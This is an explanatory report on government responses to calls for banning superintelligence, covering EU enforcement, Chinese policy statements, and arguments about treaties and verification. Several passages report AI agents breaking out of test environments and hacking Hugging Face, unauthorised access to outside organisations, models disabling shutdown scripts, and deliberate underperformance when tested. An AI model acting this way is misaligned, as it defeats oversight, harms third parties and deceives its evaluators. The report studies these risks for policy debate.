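Members of the European Parliament can put written questions to the Commission, which normally has six weeks to reply. No written question about a ban on superintelligence, a pause or the October 2025 statement seems to have attracted notice, nor has any answer to one, so the Commission may have had no such question to deflect.

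The nearest exchange was about staff. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, "including over 40 in its AI safety unit", according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. She said most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

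When Müller asked for a number, she told him that 40 people work on safety, a more direct answer than many British peers received. It is less clear that she answered his second question, because the figure doesn't show whether 40 people are enough to examine every frontier model that reaches Europe.

Some members pressed the Commission from the other side. In September 2024 the French member Mathilde Androuët raised the regrets of Gabriele Mazzini, who had led the drafting of the AI Act at the Commission. She pointed out in *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Androuët, 2024) that the EU and Britain together had received only 2% of AI patents between 2010 and 2022, compared with 61% for China. She accepted that AI had dangers but insisted that Europe had to remain competitive.

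In the first half of 2026, the Parliament debated Mythos, a model that its American maker thought too dangerous to release broadly. The main demand was for European alternatives to it. Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* that Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister speaking for the member states, called cooperation with industry "essential". Raouna also pointed to the powers that the Commission would gain in August. Building European alternatives is a reasonable response to dependence on an American company, but it does nothing about loss of control.

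In February 2026 Maxime Fournes, the head of the campaign group PauseAI, told European parliamentarians that the AI Act "was not designed" to deal with the danger from a race to build superintelligence. PauseAI's own account, *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, says that those present agreed about the risks, which falls well short of asking the Commission for a ban.

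### Simplification and competitiveness

While the duties for large models were taking effect, the Commission was loosening other rules. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation, partly by making companies disclose evidence. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter had wanted liability for such harm. A revised law on defective products now covers software and will provide some limited liability. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it.

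On 19 November 2025, four weeks after the *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared, the Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. The main delay was to the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. In May 2026, the Parliament and the member states agreed on a version that moved the start of most of these rules from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices would start in August 2028.

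This matters less for superintelligence, because the negotiators left the systemic-risk duties largely unchanged and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. A campaigner against superintelligence could reasonably prefer this outcome to a two-year delay in inspecting frontier models, even if recruitment software were then inspected on time. Still, a Commission trying to reduce regulation was unlikely to propose the strictest AI rule in the world.

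In *State of the Union 2026 Address*, her annual speech to the Parliament in September, Ursula von der Leyen (2026) said, "Kickstarting Europe's economy is our number one priority." She said the Commission's 12 simplification packages, which included the AI proposal, were saving businesses and others about €17 billion a year in administrative costs.

National leaders also stressed competitiveness when they discussed AI in Dublin in November 2026. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that von der Leyen said in 2025 that the EU was "massively investing" in AI "gigafactories", large computing centres where European start-ups could train advanced models. These centres could train medical models or far more powerful systems.

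### From "next year" to "slow down"

In a speech about the EU budget in May 2025, von der Leyen said that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. Officials had previously expected this around 2050. In November 2025, 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the claim, which they said relied on company leaders' marketing rather than scientific evidence (MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025)). More than 200 people had signed the request within about a week. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) complained that she had also echoed the companies' speculation about superintelligence.

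The critics were right to ask where she got her date, because people who sell AI benefit from such forecasts. But the forecast has held up fairly well. By late 2026 AI systems reasoned better than most people in many fields, though "human reasoning" is too vague a term to say exactly when they reached it. She used the forecast to argue about how the EU should spend its money, and did not suggest that Europe should prevent AI from advancing further.

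In her September 2026 address, von der Leyen came much closer to supporting some kind of halt. She said that the chief executives of leading AI companies now thought it was "time to slow down" on "self-recursive" models, presumably meaning AI that improves itself. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she added, as Soares and Jahangir reported.

Her proposal was mild compared with her diagnosis. She told the Parliament that she would invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026)). This would let the companies set the pace, with her help. The offer was strange, because the institution she heads had gained the power to inspect and fine those companies six weeks earlier. She could have asked the AI Office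 to find out whether any of them had let AI improve itself without adequate checks, since the code already covers that.

Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing von der Leyen use the words of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, "copied almost wholesale". The scientists had made much the same complaint in 2025, when she was repeating the companies' promises rather than their warnings. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute thought she was "unusually direct" about the dangers, but he still wanted clear red lines and asked what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control. The speech did not answer that question, which is a fair one, though a meeting was never likely to satisfy his institute.

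Von der Leyen also said that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to gain the most from it. A government that believes this gives up less by supporting a ban than one that wants to build the most powerful models itself, though she did not draw that conclusion.

Virkkunen seems to have made no comparable prediction about when AI will pass human ability. Her main statement on control came on 14 October 2026 at a conference in Dublin, where she said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The wording comes from the call that von der Leyen and the other leaders had signed in September. Bot Mutiny's blog post *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays the fuller quotation from Euronews. Virkkunen added that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the AI Act, a commitment to enforce existing law.

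### The agents that got out

The first real test of that law concerns the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations the same summer. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October Virkkunen said that the first such requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One subject was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

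In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So the Commission has not formally accused either company.

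The case will probably depend on the research exemption, because both incidents happened during testing. Some lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't cover them. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission might also rely on the exception for real-world testing, because the agents reached Hugging Face, a real platform. But the Act seems to mean planned trials, and the agents were not meant to go there.

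If the Commission's reading prevails, companies will have to follow the rules inside their laboratories, at least for models they intend to sell in Europe. That would close much of the loophole for a superintelligence project. If the lawyers are right, the EU's main substitute for a ban applies only after the stage that campaigners fear most, and the Parliament and the member states would have to change the law to cover that stage.

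### Nine governments in Paris

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 was mainly President Macron's initiative. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. France, Finland and the Netherlands are the only EU members among them, and the Commission is absent. Its absence may not mean much, because von der Leyen had signed the leaders' call in September, when France had not. Britain signed in Paris, three weeks before Burnham proposed his own agreement.

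The governments promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to risks from growing autonomy, "including loss of control". They also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and to set up mechanisms to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use".

That last promise covers the stage that the AI Act may not. However, it is voluntary, and it only commits a company to having an off switch. The text sets no deadline and no level of risk at which a developer has to stop. The French safety group CeSIA said that the call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

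The promise also covers only operations "within their control", so it would not help with a model that had copied itself onto somebody else's computers. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed. An off switch would not have helped against OpenAI's agents in the summer until someone knew it was needed.

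## How did China respond, and what does it say about losing control of AI?

Chinese officials have warned since 2023 that humans could lose control of AI, and President Xi Jinping gave the same warning in July 2026. Some prominent Chinese scientists have signed or endorsed stronger warnings, and one signed the pause letter. But no Chinese official is known to have supported slowing the development of AI, let alone prohibiting superintelligence.

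### Two speakers at the Security Council

On 18 July 2023 two Chinese speakers addressed the UN Security Council about AI. Zeng Yi, who directs a centre for AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He also signed the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, wanted to stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and to ensure that "mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes both speeches. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence.

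Only Zhang spoke for the government. His call for a stop button may be the closest a Chinese official has come to endorsing a halt, but he wanted people to be able to stop AI in an emergency, not to stop it now. His speech created no duties for Chinese companies.

Several other senior scientists share Zeng's worries. Andrew Yao, who helps lead China's AI safety institute with Zeng and Xue Lan, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". In April 2026 Zeng told a panel with Bernie Sanders that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Zeng works for a state academy and has been saying such things for years, which suggests that the government tolerates these views but is weak evidence that it agrees with them.

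Other advisers take the opposite view. On 2 December 2026, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He was not speaking for the government either.

The Chinese government is not known to have commented on the 2023 pause letter or the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, though a spokesperson may have answered a question about one of them at a routine briefing without attracting attention abroad. Neither text was addressed to China in particular, so even complete silence would not show what the government thought.

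### The 2023 initiative and the nuclear agreement

Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, about two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration. *Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu* (Ma, 2025) later summarised it as a call for AI that people can monitor and trace, better laws to keep AI "under human control", and equal rights and rules for all countries. China also supported UN discussions on creating an international institution to govern AI, almost three years before the 22 leaders suggested exploring one.

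The initiative is a diplomatic proposal, so Chinese companies can legally ignore it. Ma also praised the Chinese company DeepSeek for its technological breakthroughs and wanted "continuous breakthroughs in AI innovation". Chinese officials often combine these two messages, apparently seeing no tension between them.

The agreement with the most obvious practical content came in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is a political commitment, not a treaty, and it doesn't provide for inspections. But Xi commands China's armed forces, so his commitment probably influences them more than a published guideline influences a software company.

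The nuclear agreement shows that the two governments can publicly accept the same limit on AI, but a ban on superintelligence would require far more of both. The agreement covers only one use of AI. Neither country had to give up a model it wanted to build, and neither was likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war.

### What the safety frameworks cover

China's most explicit warnings about losing control of AI come from a standards committee. In September 2024, the committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The drafters said future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

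The September 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework added that humans might lose control of AI after a sudden "leap" in its intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. An expert commentary on the Chinese regulator's website later explained that this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. British ministers did not go nearly so far when members of the House of Lords asked them about superintelligence that winter.

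Neither version is a law, and the committee cannot order anyone to stop training a model. But companies have a reason to read its frameworks, because Chinese regulators use some of its technical standards when they vet public chatbots.

The binding rules for Chinese companies mostly concern products. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, companies are responsible for the generative AI services they offer to the public in China. The measures exempt research and development that the public cannot use, so they would not apply to a Chinese laboratory that trained a far more capable model for its own use.

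In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which The Straits Times describes as a step towards more specific rules. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers have to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. It is unclear what penalty, if any, developers would face for not following the guidelines.

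### A plan for the world, July 2025

Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan. He said finding a balance between development and security "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society", SpaceDaily reported. China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day, renewing its call for a widely accepted safety framework. Like the 2023 initiative, the plan was a proposal to other countries and did not bind companies in China.

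That September, Ma told a UN meeting that global governance should protect every country's right to develop AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). A right to develop AI need not include a right to develop superintelligence, but it is an awkward starting point for negotiating a ban.

### Xi's speech and Framework 3.0

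Xi spoke at the same conference on 17 July 2026. He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to ensure that "AI is always under human control", and said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*).

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, that this was Xi's first known AI-specific reference to loss of control. She was not convinced that Chinese leaders shared the worry about superintelligence common among Western safety researchers. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Her caution is reasonable, although the preference for domestic technology is a harder way to explain a reference to "loss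 of control" in a speech about thinking machines.

Xi said China wanted "this fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability", and he did not propose slowing down. Three years earlier Zhang had feared that AI would become a runaway horse, and both men seem to have thought the answer was better control. Xi also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a standard Chinese complaint about American restrictions on technology. The foreign ministry had used almost the same words in reply to Vance's Paris speech, according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025).

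Chinese officials treat Xi's speeches as guidance on what to do next, even though they are not law. The third version of the safety framework followed two months later. Its stated aim was to find answers to the four questions Xi had asked in Shanghai, the first of which was how to get along with thinking machines. It also repeated his list of measures: laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response.

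National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) went further than Xi on one subject, recursive self-improvement. Its Chinese text says that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own progress this way, and that people should be alert to whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. Burnham warned MPs about the same process 11 weeks later.

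They also listed recent incidents without naming the companies. Some models had disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, others had deliberately performed worse when they detected that they were being tested, and some had broken out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. The last description fits the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face.

The committee mostly proposes better management. In one sentence of their principles, the drafters give development and security equal weight, name innovation as the first priority, and describe preventing risk as both the starting point and the goal. An official could quote that sentence to support almost any policy. The drafters also want research into shared rules for catastrophic risks, which could in theory lead to a prohibition. But they count foreign export controls as an AI safety risk because these can cut off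 the supply of chips. An American official who sees chip controls as a way to slow a dangerous race would find that hard to accept.

### The foreign ministry's reply, 14 September 2026

The new framework came out on 14 September, at the opening of a cybersecurity event in Jinan (China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026)). The same day, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave China's best-known reply to a call for restraint. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published his essay on slowing AI two days earlier, with support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

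Guo said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would "only disrupt the process of global AI governance", according to an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He seems to dismiss the executives' fears about AI. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, also interpreted China's response as a rejection of the calls to slow down.

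The agency's Chinese report gives a fuller version of the question (吴 and 曹 (2026), in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*). The reporter mentioned the call for a slowdown and Amodei's statement that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security, then asked for comment on both. The Chinese phrase translated as "fear-mongering" literally means spreading threat narratives of various kinds. It could refer to the threat from AI, but it fits the supposed threat from China at least as well.

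The state broadcaster's version, as relayed in Yicai's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), supports the second reading. It describes the question as being about American companies calling Chinese AI a threat and doesn't mention a slowdown. Chinese state media thus told Chinese viewers that Guo was responding to the part of the question about the alleged threat, but told English readers that he was responding to the part about a slowdown.

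Beijing had reasons to dislike the essay besides its call for a slowdown. Amodei wanted Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and hoped to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). He also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026)). Its editorials are not government statements, however.

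Guo's reply is therefore good evidence that China rejected Amodei's package, which would have required China to slow down and fall further behind. It is much weaker evidence of China's view on a halt that applied equally to both countries, which nobody had asked him about. Guo replied on the same day that Trump dismissed guardrails for AI, so on Monday evening both governments seemed hostile to the executives' proposal, though for different reasons.

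Guo had another chance to address the calls for a slowdown on Tuesday, when a reporter asked about them and about how China assessed the risks of AI. He spoke of the need to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He pointed to the new framework and said that no single country or company could solve the problem alone. He answered the question about risk fairly well and offered a substitute measure but, as reported, did not say whether anyone should slow down.

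### Why no legislator pressed him

Foreign ministry briefings are one of the few places where anyone questions a Chinese official in public and can follow up the next day. The legislature rarely questions officials publicly. The National People's Congress has nearly 3,000 deputies and meets in full for about a week each March. The Communist Party controls who becomes a deputy and settles policy before the congress votes, and there is no opposition party to gain from embarrassing a minister.

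Deputies have a stronger formal right to question ministries than American senators do, because the constitution requires ministries to answer, but they almost never use it at the national level. They are much more likely to send written suggestions, to which ministries reply in writing, sometimes publicly. A deputy may have suggested a limit on advanced AI this way without attracting notice, but the exchange would have been more like a letter to a government department than the debate in which Lord Hunt asked for a moratorium.

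There are few records of the Chinese government deflecting calls for a prohibition as the British government did, mainly because few people in China had the chance to ask for one. A new law could give them a slightly better chance. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, who coordinates AI policy at the foreign ministry, said that China was speeding up its law-making on AI (Sun (2026), in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*). The National People's Congress usually publishes draft laws for comment, so Chinese scientists who want a prohibition could propose one, although no minister would have to reply in public.

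### Would China negotiate a halt?

MIRI thinks the Chinese statements show a desire to coordinate on the problem of AI. The statements support a modest version of that claim. For three years, officials from an ambassador up to the president have asked for international rules and spoken of human control, and China has agreed to one limit with the United States. It would be surprising if Beijing refused even to discuss the subject.

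The case for a treaty is weaker. MIRI set out to collect encouraging statements and published them two months before Guo's reply. It quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control but leaves out his complaint about national security, which comes next in the speech. None of the official statements it quotes supports slowing development or prohibiting superintelligence.

Meanwhile, the state has backed rapid AI development. Ng and Chan (2026) reported in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* that China's five-year plan to 2030 makes AI progress a priority. During the conference Xi opened in July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it called the world's largest open-source model. By August, the model had bypassed the controls of a British AI Security Institute test environment, according to The Straits Times. Copies of an open model can run anywhere, so neither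 Moonshot nor the government could press Zhang's stop button on all of them.

Some specialists in DigiChina's collection saw a real but limited change. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought Chinese leaders were taking safety more seriously because Chinese models were approaching the frontier. But she noted that China still placed only modest requirements on the underlying models, and she could not yet tell whether the change was strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish. Those measures would be substitutes for a prohibition, like the ones Western governments chose.

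The warnings could be sincere and still not lead to a ban. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A government that believes this can worry about losing control and spend money on preventing it while building more capable models as fast as it can. Framework 3.0 casts some doubt on that belief by raising the possibility that self-improving AI might outrun human control. Someone hoping to persuade Beijing to support a ban would do better to start with that possibility than with another quotation about human control.

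China also risks little by calling for a UN institution while the United States rejects global governance of AI. An American offer to accept the same limits and inspections as China would be a better test of China's sincerity. China would then have to open its laboratories to inspectors or explain why it refused.

Before Xi's planned state visit to the United States in September, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster hinted at Beijing's terms. It said that Washington must first prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). If this reflected official thinking, Beijing was demanding reciprocity, which a treaty would need. The demand was hard for Washington to meet because the Trump administration had revoked the only federal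 reporting duty on frontier developers.

The American and Chinese governments had agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI. By September, concerns about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Neither government has endorsed a ban since. In a 2025 conversation with a newspaper columnist, Vance asked whether China would pause if America did, but Washington does not appear to have publicly asked Beijing.

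## What reasons did governments give against a ban, and do they hold?

Officials gave five main reasons that would count against a ban on superintelligence, although they were often responding to milder proposals, such as a slowdown or compulsory testing. Some are good reasons for a country not to ban it alone, but not for refusing to negotiate a treaty. Officials have not always distinguished between a national ban and a treaty.

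When Lord Hunt asked about an international moratorium in January 2026, Baroness Lloyd's answer included a description of Ofcom's recruitment of online safety experts (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a British law to slow or regulate frontier AI, saying that no single country could pass one (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*, 2026). He presumably meant that such a law would not work without other countries. That is an argument for an international agreement, which his government is seeking, but only on Burnham's four guardrails.

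President Trump told the UN in September that international control of AI was a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). Like Kratsios's objection to global governance in 2025, this objection does not apply to a purely American ban. Officials reject a national ban by pointing to China, but an agreement with China is the obvious remedy for that problem. Someone who rejects both has to show that a national ban would fail and that an international ban would be worse than none.

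### Would a rival carry on?

The reason American officials gave most often was that China might not pause if America did, a question Vance raised. It is a strong reason against a national ban, and even people who want a halt largely accept it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, set out a draft agreement between the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

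It doesn't follow that a treaty would fail, because the purpose of a treaty is to make the rival stop too. An example with invented numbers shows what this depends on. Two states each decide whether to halt or to build superintelligence. If both halt, each gets 6. If one builds alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both build, each gets 5. But if anyone builds, there is a probability *q* of a catastrophe in which both states lose 100. One state's average result is then:

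| | Rival halts | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | 6 | 0 − 100*q* |
| **Build** | 10 − 100*q* | 5 − 100*q* |

If the rival halts, building is better only when 10 − 100*q* is more than 6, so *q* must be below 4%. If the rival builds, the danger is the same whatever the first state does, so building is always better, by 5 points. Officials who treat the race as unavoidable are describing the case where *q* is below 4%, in which each state builds regardless of the other and both end up with less than the 6 they would get if both halted.

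When *q* is above 4%, a mutual halt is stable because neither state gains by breaking it, but a mutual race is also stable because neither gains by being the only one to stop. The outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. If *q* is 10%, a state does better by halting if it thinks there is at least a 45% chance that its rival will halt too. If *q* is 5%, that chance must be at least 83%, and a state can only be that confident if it trusts its rival or can check what its rival is doing.

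The payoffs so far include no added danger from a second builder. Suppose it adds a risk *r*, because either project can go wrong and a race leaves both with less time for safety work. A state whose rival is building gets −100*q* if it halts and 5 − 100(*q* + *r*) if it joins in. Halting unilaterally is better if *r* is more than 5%. If *q* is also above 4%, halting is better whatever the rival does, so a state has reason to halt even without trust or inspectors.

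The example assumes that there are only two states, that they decide once and at the same time, and that they agree about the risk. It ignores ways of slowing a rival, such as withholding chips. It also gives a state that halts alone a payoff of 0, but Vance spoke of Americans being "enslaved", which would be much worse. If that payoff is −50 instead, a mutual halt is still stable when *q* is above 4%, but at a *q* of 10% each state has to be about 90% sure that the other will stop before it stops itself. Fear of China is therefore a better argument for strict inspections than it is against a treaty.

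A state that expects to win the race also has less to gain from a deal, and Trump seems to see America this way. On 26 September, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, he said that America was leading "by a lot" and that he "would rather not integrate" its efforts with China's, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also likened fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming. In the example, this amounts to saying that *q* is close to zero, so America should build regardless of what China does. If that is his view, he disagrees with the campaigners mostly about the danger, and China matters less to that disagreement than he suggests.

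His critics think the danger is much greater. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. Hunt adds in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that governments racing for a military advantage could lose control of weapons systems that they embed AI in. He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can agree on difficult things. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because by the 1990s most armies had little use for chemical weapons, whereas every large power wants better AI.

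The United States could test whether China would carry on by offering an equal halt with inspections. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the September summit while Trump resisted curbs, and Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's position. But China has not offered to stop. Analysts who spoke to CBS News for *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* saw distrust between the two countries as the obstacle, as we would expect from the example for any *q* somewhat above 4%.

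### Can a law define superintelligence?

British ministers from both main parties raised problems of definition or scope. On 26 January 2026, Lloyd told peers that superintelligence was "the subject of ongoing debate regarding its definition", according to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). In May 2024 her Conservative predecessor, Viscount Camrose, resisted a broader AI bill partly because acting early risked "legislating too narrowly", according to LBC's *‘Deeper understanding’ of AI risks is needed before new laws* (2024).

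Lawyers can define superintelligence, and several bills already do. The serious problem is that a laboratory needs to know before it starts training a system whether that system would be legal. Published proposals address this by setting the legal limit at three different points.

The bills from Sobel and from Sanders and Casar define superintelligence by what a system can do. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes stopping earlier, at artificial general intelligence. Capability is the closest of the three to the danger and the hardest to judge in advance. The British government has nevertheless accepted a capability rule for another harm. Kanishka Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that developers would face a distinct criminal liability over their models' ability to create child sexual abuse material. That ability is much easier to test for than the ability to overpower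 a government, but the rule shows that ministers are willing to regulate what a model can do as well as how people use it.

A second option is to limit the computing power used in training, which companies can calculate beforehand. Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. DeepSeek's R1, which nobody thinks is a superintelligence, took about four times as much computing as the limit would allow. The proposal sets the limit low because no one knows at what scale models become dangerous. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train general-purpose replacements on the same scale.

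Even a low limit on computing wouldn't stay safe for long. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today could be matched in a little over four years by one that takes 10^22, and its developer would no longer need permission. A single invention can speed up the decline. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of seven.

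Both drafts therefore add a third restriction, on research. Sobel's draft covers AI that does AI research with little human direction. The MIRI draft would also forbid people to do research that leads towards superintelligence or would defeat the monitoring, with exceptions for narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would count as evidence of forbidden research.

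Many researchers would object that a halt harms safety research, because that research overlaps with work on making models more capable. Training models on people's judgements of their answers began partly as safety research, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Under the MIRI draft, scientists could go on studying existing models. But one suggested condition for lifting the halt is a "years-long track record" of solving alignment problems, and researchers would have to build that record without stronger models to test their methods on. A technique that controls today's models might fail on more capable ones. Scher and colleagues also don't want to rely on AI to do the safety research, since early systems might be untrustworthy or not capable enough. That is prudent, but it could make the halt very long.

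The difficulty of defining superintelligence is thus a poor reason to reject every ban, because a law needs a line that people can apply, and that line can fall well short of superintelligence. A better objection is that any such line would forbid a lot of harmless work. Legislators could draw the line much closer to dangerous systems if scientists could predict a model's dangerous abilities before training it, but Scher and colleagues say that no reliable methods for this exist.

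### Could anyone check?

In a speech on 12 October, Narayan said that companies were openly distributing increasingly capable models, which "make it impossible to be an isolated island", and that no country could deal with such problems alone (Narayan 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Reynolds similarly said that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

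The argument that a ban would be hard to enforce holds for Britain acting alone, because people there could still download a dangerous model that a foreign company had published. But open distribution strengthens the case for a treaty. Nobody can recall a model once copies have spread, so the only reliable time to stop it is before training. The enforcement argument is also weaker in the United States, where several leading laboratories are based and Congress could send in inspectors.

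A treaty would need a way to detect violations. Scher and colleagues propose tracking chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones that few companies can make. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers, spying and surprise inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building. Inspectors would first check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need continuing physical access until engineers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips themselves.

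A rough calculation supports the limit of 16 chips, strict as it looks. If each chip managed 10^15 operations a second, about half of an H100's maximum for low-precision arithmetic, 16 of them would take about two years to carry out 10^24 operations. A hundred such groups, linked without loss of speed, would take about a week. Inspectors could therefore ignore one small laboratory but not a hidden network of them.

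Research is harder to check than large computing clusters, which use enough electricity to attract attention. The drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. But a small group with a new idea might still go unnoticed.

Inspections also would not stop a state from openly breaking the agreement. The MIRI draft lets countries keep their chips, so a government that left the agreement could resume building quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay it by a decade or more, but would also end most of today's uses of AI. The coalition would respond with diplomacy and sanctions. Its members might then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, which would be alarming if there were nuclear powers on both sides.

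The monitoring scheme may already be out of date. Its drafters thought it would have been enough if governments had adopted it at the time. They warned that once AI could do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them. In November 2026 the directors of the AI Security Institute told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models. Inspectors might now need to know what a company's existing models are working on, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

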